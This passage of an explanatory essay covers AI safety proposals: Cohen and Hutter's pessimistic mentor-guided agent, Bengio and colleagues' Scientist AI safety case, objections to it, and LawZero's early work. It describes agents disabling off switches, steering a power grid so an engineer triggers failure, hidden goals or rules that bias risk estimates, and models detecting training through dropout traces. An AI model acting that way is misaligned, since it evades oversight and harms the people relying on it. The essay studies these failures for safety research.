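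The agent therefore has to be extremely pessimistic. If the trap has a prior weight of one in a billion, then for 99% confidence the agent needs a set of environments that leaves out at most one part in 100 billion of its belief. Watching the mentor first can help because it can raise the weights of the real environment and the trap together.

The guarantee requires the agent's priors to give some weight to the real environment, to the mentor's actual way of choosing actions, and to a trap for each event the designers want to avoid. Real rewards must also stay above some positive minimum. No practical algorithm for a powerful agent of this kind exists, and Cohen and Hutter offer theirs as an ideal for others to approximate.

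If the agent considers the traps, it also has no reason to pursue its goal through unprecedented events. For example, if nobody has ever disabled its off switch, its worst-case reward for doing so is zero. Unlike the robot in the off-switch game, it doesn't need to be unsure about what people want.

However, the guarantee covers only the final step towards an event. Cohen and Hutter describe a mentor who chooses between heads and tails by flipping a fair coin, although heads gives twice the reward. The agent learns to choose heads more often, so an observer eventually becomes 99% sure that the choices don't come from a fair coin. This would rarely happen if the mentor made every choice. If the agent is pessimistic enough, the theorem implies that the mentor probably makes the choice that finally convinces the observer. Similarly, an agent could bring a power grid close to failure and leave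 an engineer to trigger the failure with a routine decision.

### The 2026 safety case

Scientist AI has no reward to maximise, but training could still give it a hidden goal by accident. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is unlikely under two main conditions.

One condition is that the training data must separate claims from facts. If a web page claims that the Earth is flat, the dataset records that the page made the claim, not that the Earth is flat. Only direct measurements, computer outputs and proofs count as facts. The system must also estimate whether each claim is true, since its truth is one possible explanation of why someone made it. The system therefore learns to explain people's goals and lies instead of imitating them.

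The other condition is that the effects of the predictor's answers must not influence its training or the developers' choice between versions. The predictor may still predict those effects, and the developers may add them to the data for a later predictor as ordinary observations. A company that kept whichever version its customers liked best would break this condition, even without changing any of the training code.

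Bengio and colleagues then group all possible predictors by how far they are from the ideal answers and prove that

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and C is the most that training can multiply that share by. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of training producing a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

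They expect R to be tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated errors. Suppose a harmful plan succeeds only if the predictor underestimates the risk in 20 separate answers, with a one-in-ten chance of doing so each time. If the errors are independent, the chance of all 20 is one in 10^20. They expect C to be small because training contains no signal that favours harmful predictors.

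The estimate of R is the weakest part of the argument, because errors in a neural network are not independent. A single hidden rule, such as "underestimate any risk that helps this company", could produce all 20 errors. Bengio and colleagues reply that such a pattern is still rare, whatever produces it, and that training pushes the predictor towards honest answers. But how rare it is depends on how one counts, since a short program can describe an enormous change in behaviour, as the theorem about agents that imitate trusted people showed. How common such rules are in the networks that training starts from is an empirical question.

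The guarantee is also limited by what the data can reveal. If the dataset contains no sign that a chemical is poisonous, an honest predictor may predict that it is safe. The safety case does not cover such honest mistakes, deliberate misuse, or the safety of agents built on top of the predictor.

Some predictions influence whether they come true. If an AI predicts that a bank will fail, customers may withdraw their money and cause the failure, but a prediction that the bank will survive might be equally accurate. A predictor that chose between the two could steer events. In the 2025 proposal, the system could make its forecast for an imaginary world in which it has no influence. In the 2026 version, the predictor estimates what would happen after each possible announcement, and separate code that people can inspect chooses which one to make.

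### Objections and replies

The most obvious objection is that anyone could turn a good predictor into an agent by repeatedly asking what someone with a particular goal would do next, carrying out the answer and reporting the result. The system's accurate beliefs would then serve that goal, even if it was misaligned. Bengio and colleagues acknowledged this in 2025 and proposed using a second copy of Scientist AI as a guardrail to block dangerous questions and answers. This works only if the user can't remove the guardrail. They accept that laws and treaties are needed as well as technical measures. Bengio told Fortune (2026) that even a safe method could be misused "in the wrong hands for political reasons".

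Another objection is that the true theory may have no weight in the prior. If so, the bounds don't apply, and more data may not help, as with the lawn-mowing robot that had no concept of noise. The 2026 paper's answer is that its theories can use any amount of language, mathematics and code, so every known scientific theory should be expressible. But a true theory that takes a long description starts with very little weight, so the guardrail must account for a huge number of unlikely theories. Bengio and colleagues hoped in 2024 that a guardrail could work with partial theories, like the stories people tell about what might go wrong, but left this as an open problem.

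Real systems also can't do the calculations exactly. The 2025 paper compares the search for theories to looking for mountains with only an altimeter, which shows the height of one spot at a time. A theory the search misses doesn't influence the guardrail, however plausible it is. Bengio and colleagues suggest starting with every theory human scientists have proposed and using stricter limits where the estimates are uncertain.

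Errors in the guardrail are more dangerous when a capable agent is choosing the actions. Like the robot that picks the best-looking of many options, the agent may choose an action whose risk the guardrail has underestimated. Bengio and colleagues therefore want the guardrail to be at least as capable as the agent it checks. More competence should make people safer here, provided it belongs to the guardrail, which has no goal.

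The slot machines showed how much caution can reduce usefulness. Bengio and colleagues suggest that a mentor could reduce this loss by demonstrating which actions are safe. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which presents the safety case to the public, claims there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. That claim is about the predictor's honesty. Even an honest predictor can predict that a useful action might be harmful, and a strict guardrail will then block that action.

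Finally, companies may prefer agents because agents can do more paid work. The 2025 paper cites an estimate that human-level AI would be worth about $10 quadrillion, and concedes that competition between companies and countries favours more autonomous systems. It argues that companies could keep their agents and add Scientist AI as a guardrail, and that countries might agree more readily to restrict dangerous systems if a safer one offered many of the same benefits. Critics doubt that the design will work in practice and worry that it will arrive too late, because frontier models are improving quickly and are expensive to match.

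### What LawZero has produced so far

Bengio launched the nonprofit LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 to develop the idea (LawZero, 2025). It started with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (November 2026), which describes the honest AI as still under development. A September 2026 PR Newswire release announced that Canada and Germany had jointly committed up to $300 million.

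Most of the published work is theoretical. The 2026 safety case specifies what converting the training data must achieve but gives no finished algorithm for doing it. LawZero proposes experiments to test the assumptions but reports no results.

In one experiment listed by LawZero, researchers disturbed the internal activity of existing language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters while the models processed a particular sentence, then asked them which sentence was affected. The models identified it easily, often with perfect accuracy. One of the disturbances imitated dropout, a technique that developers sometimes use during training but not afterwards. The researchers suggest that a model might be able to use such traces to detect that it is being trained. If so, hiding the obvious clues in the text would not be enough to prevent a model from detecting training.

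The version of Scientist AI that could be ready soonest has the weakest guarantee. The 2025 plan was to start by fine-tuning an existing frontier model to act as a guardrail. The 2026 safety case requires a predictor trained only on the converted data, so it does not cover a model that has already learned to imitate people. Bengio and colleagues write that experiments with such a model could still provide evidence about whether their method improves safety and reasoning.
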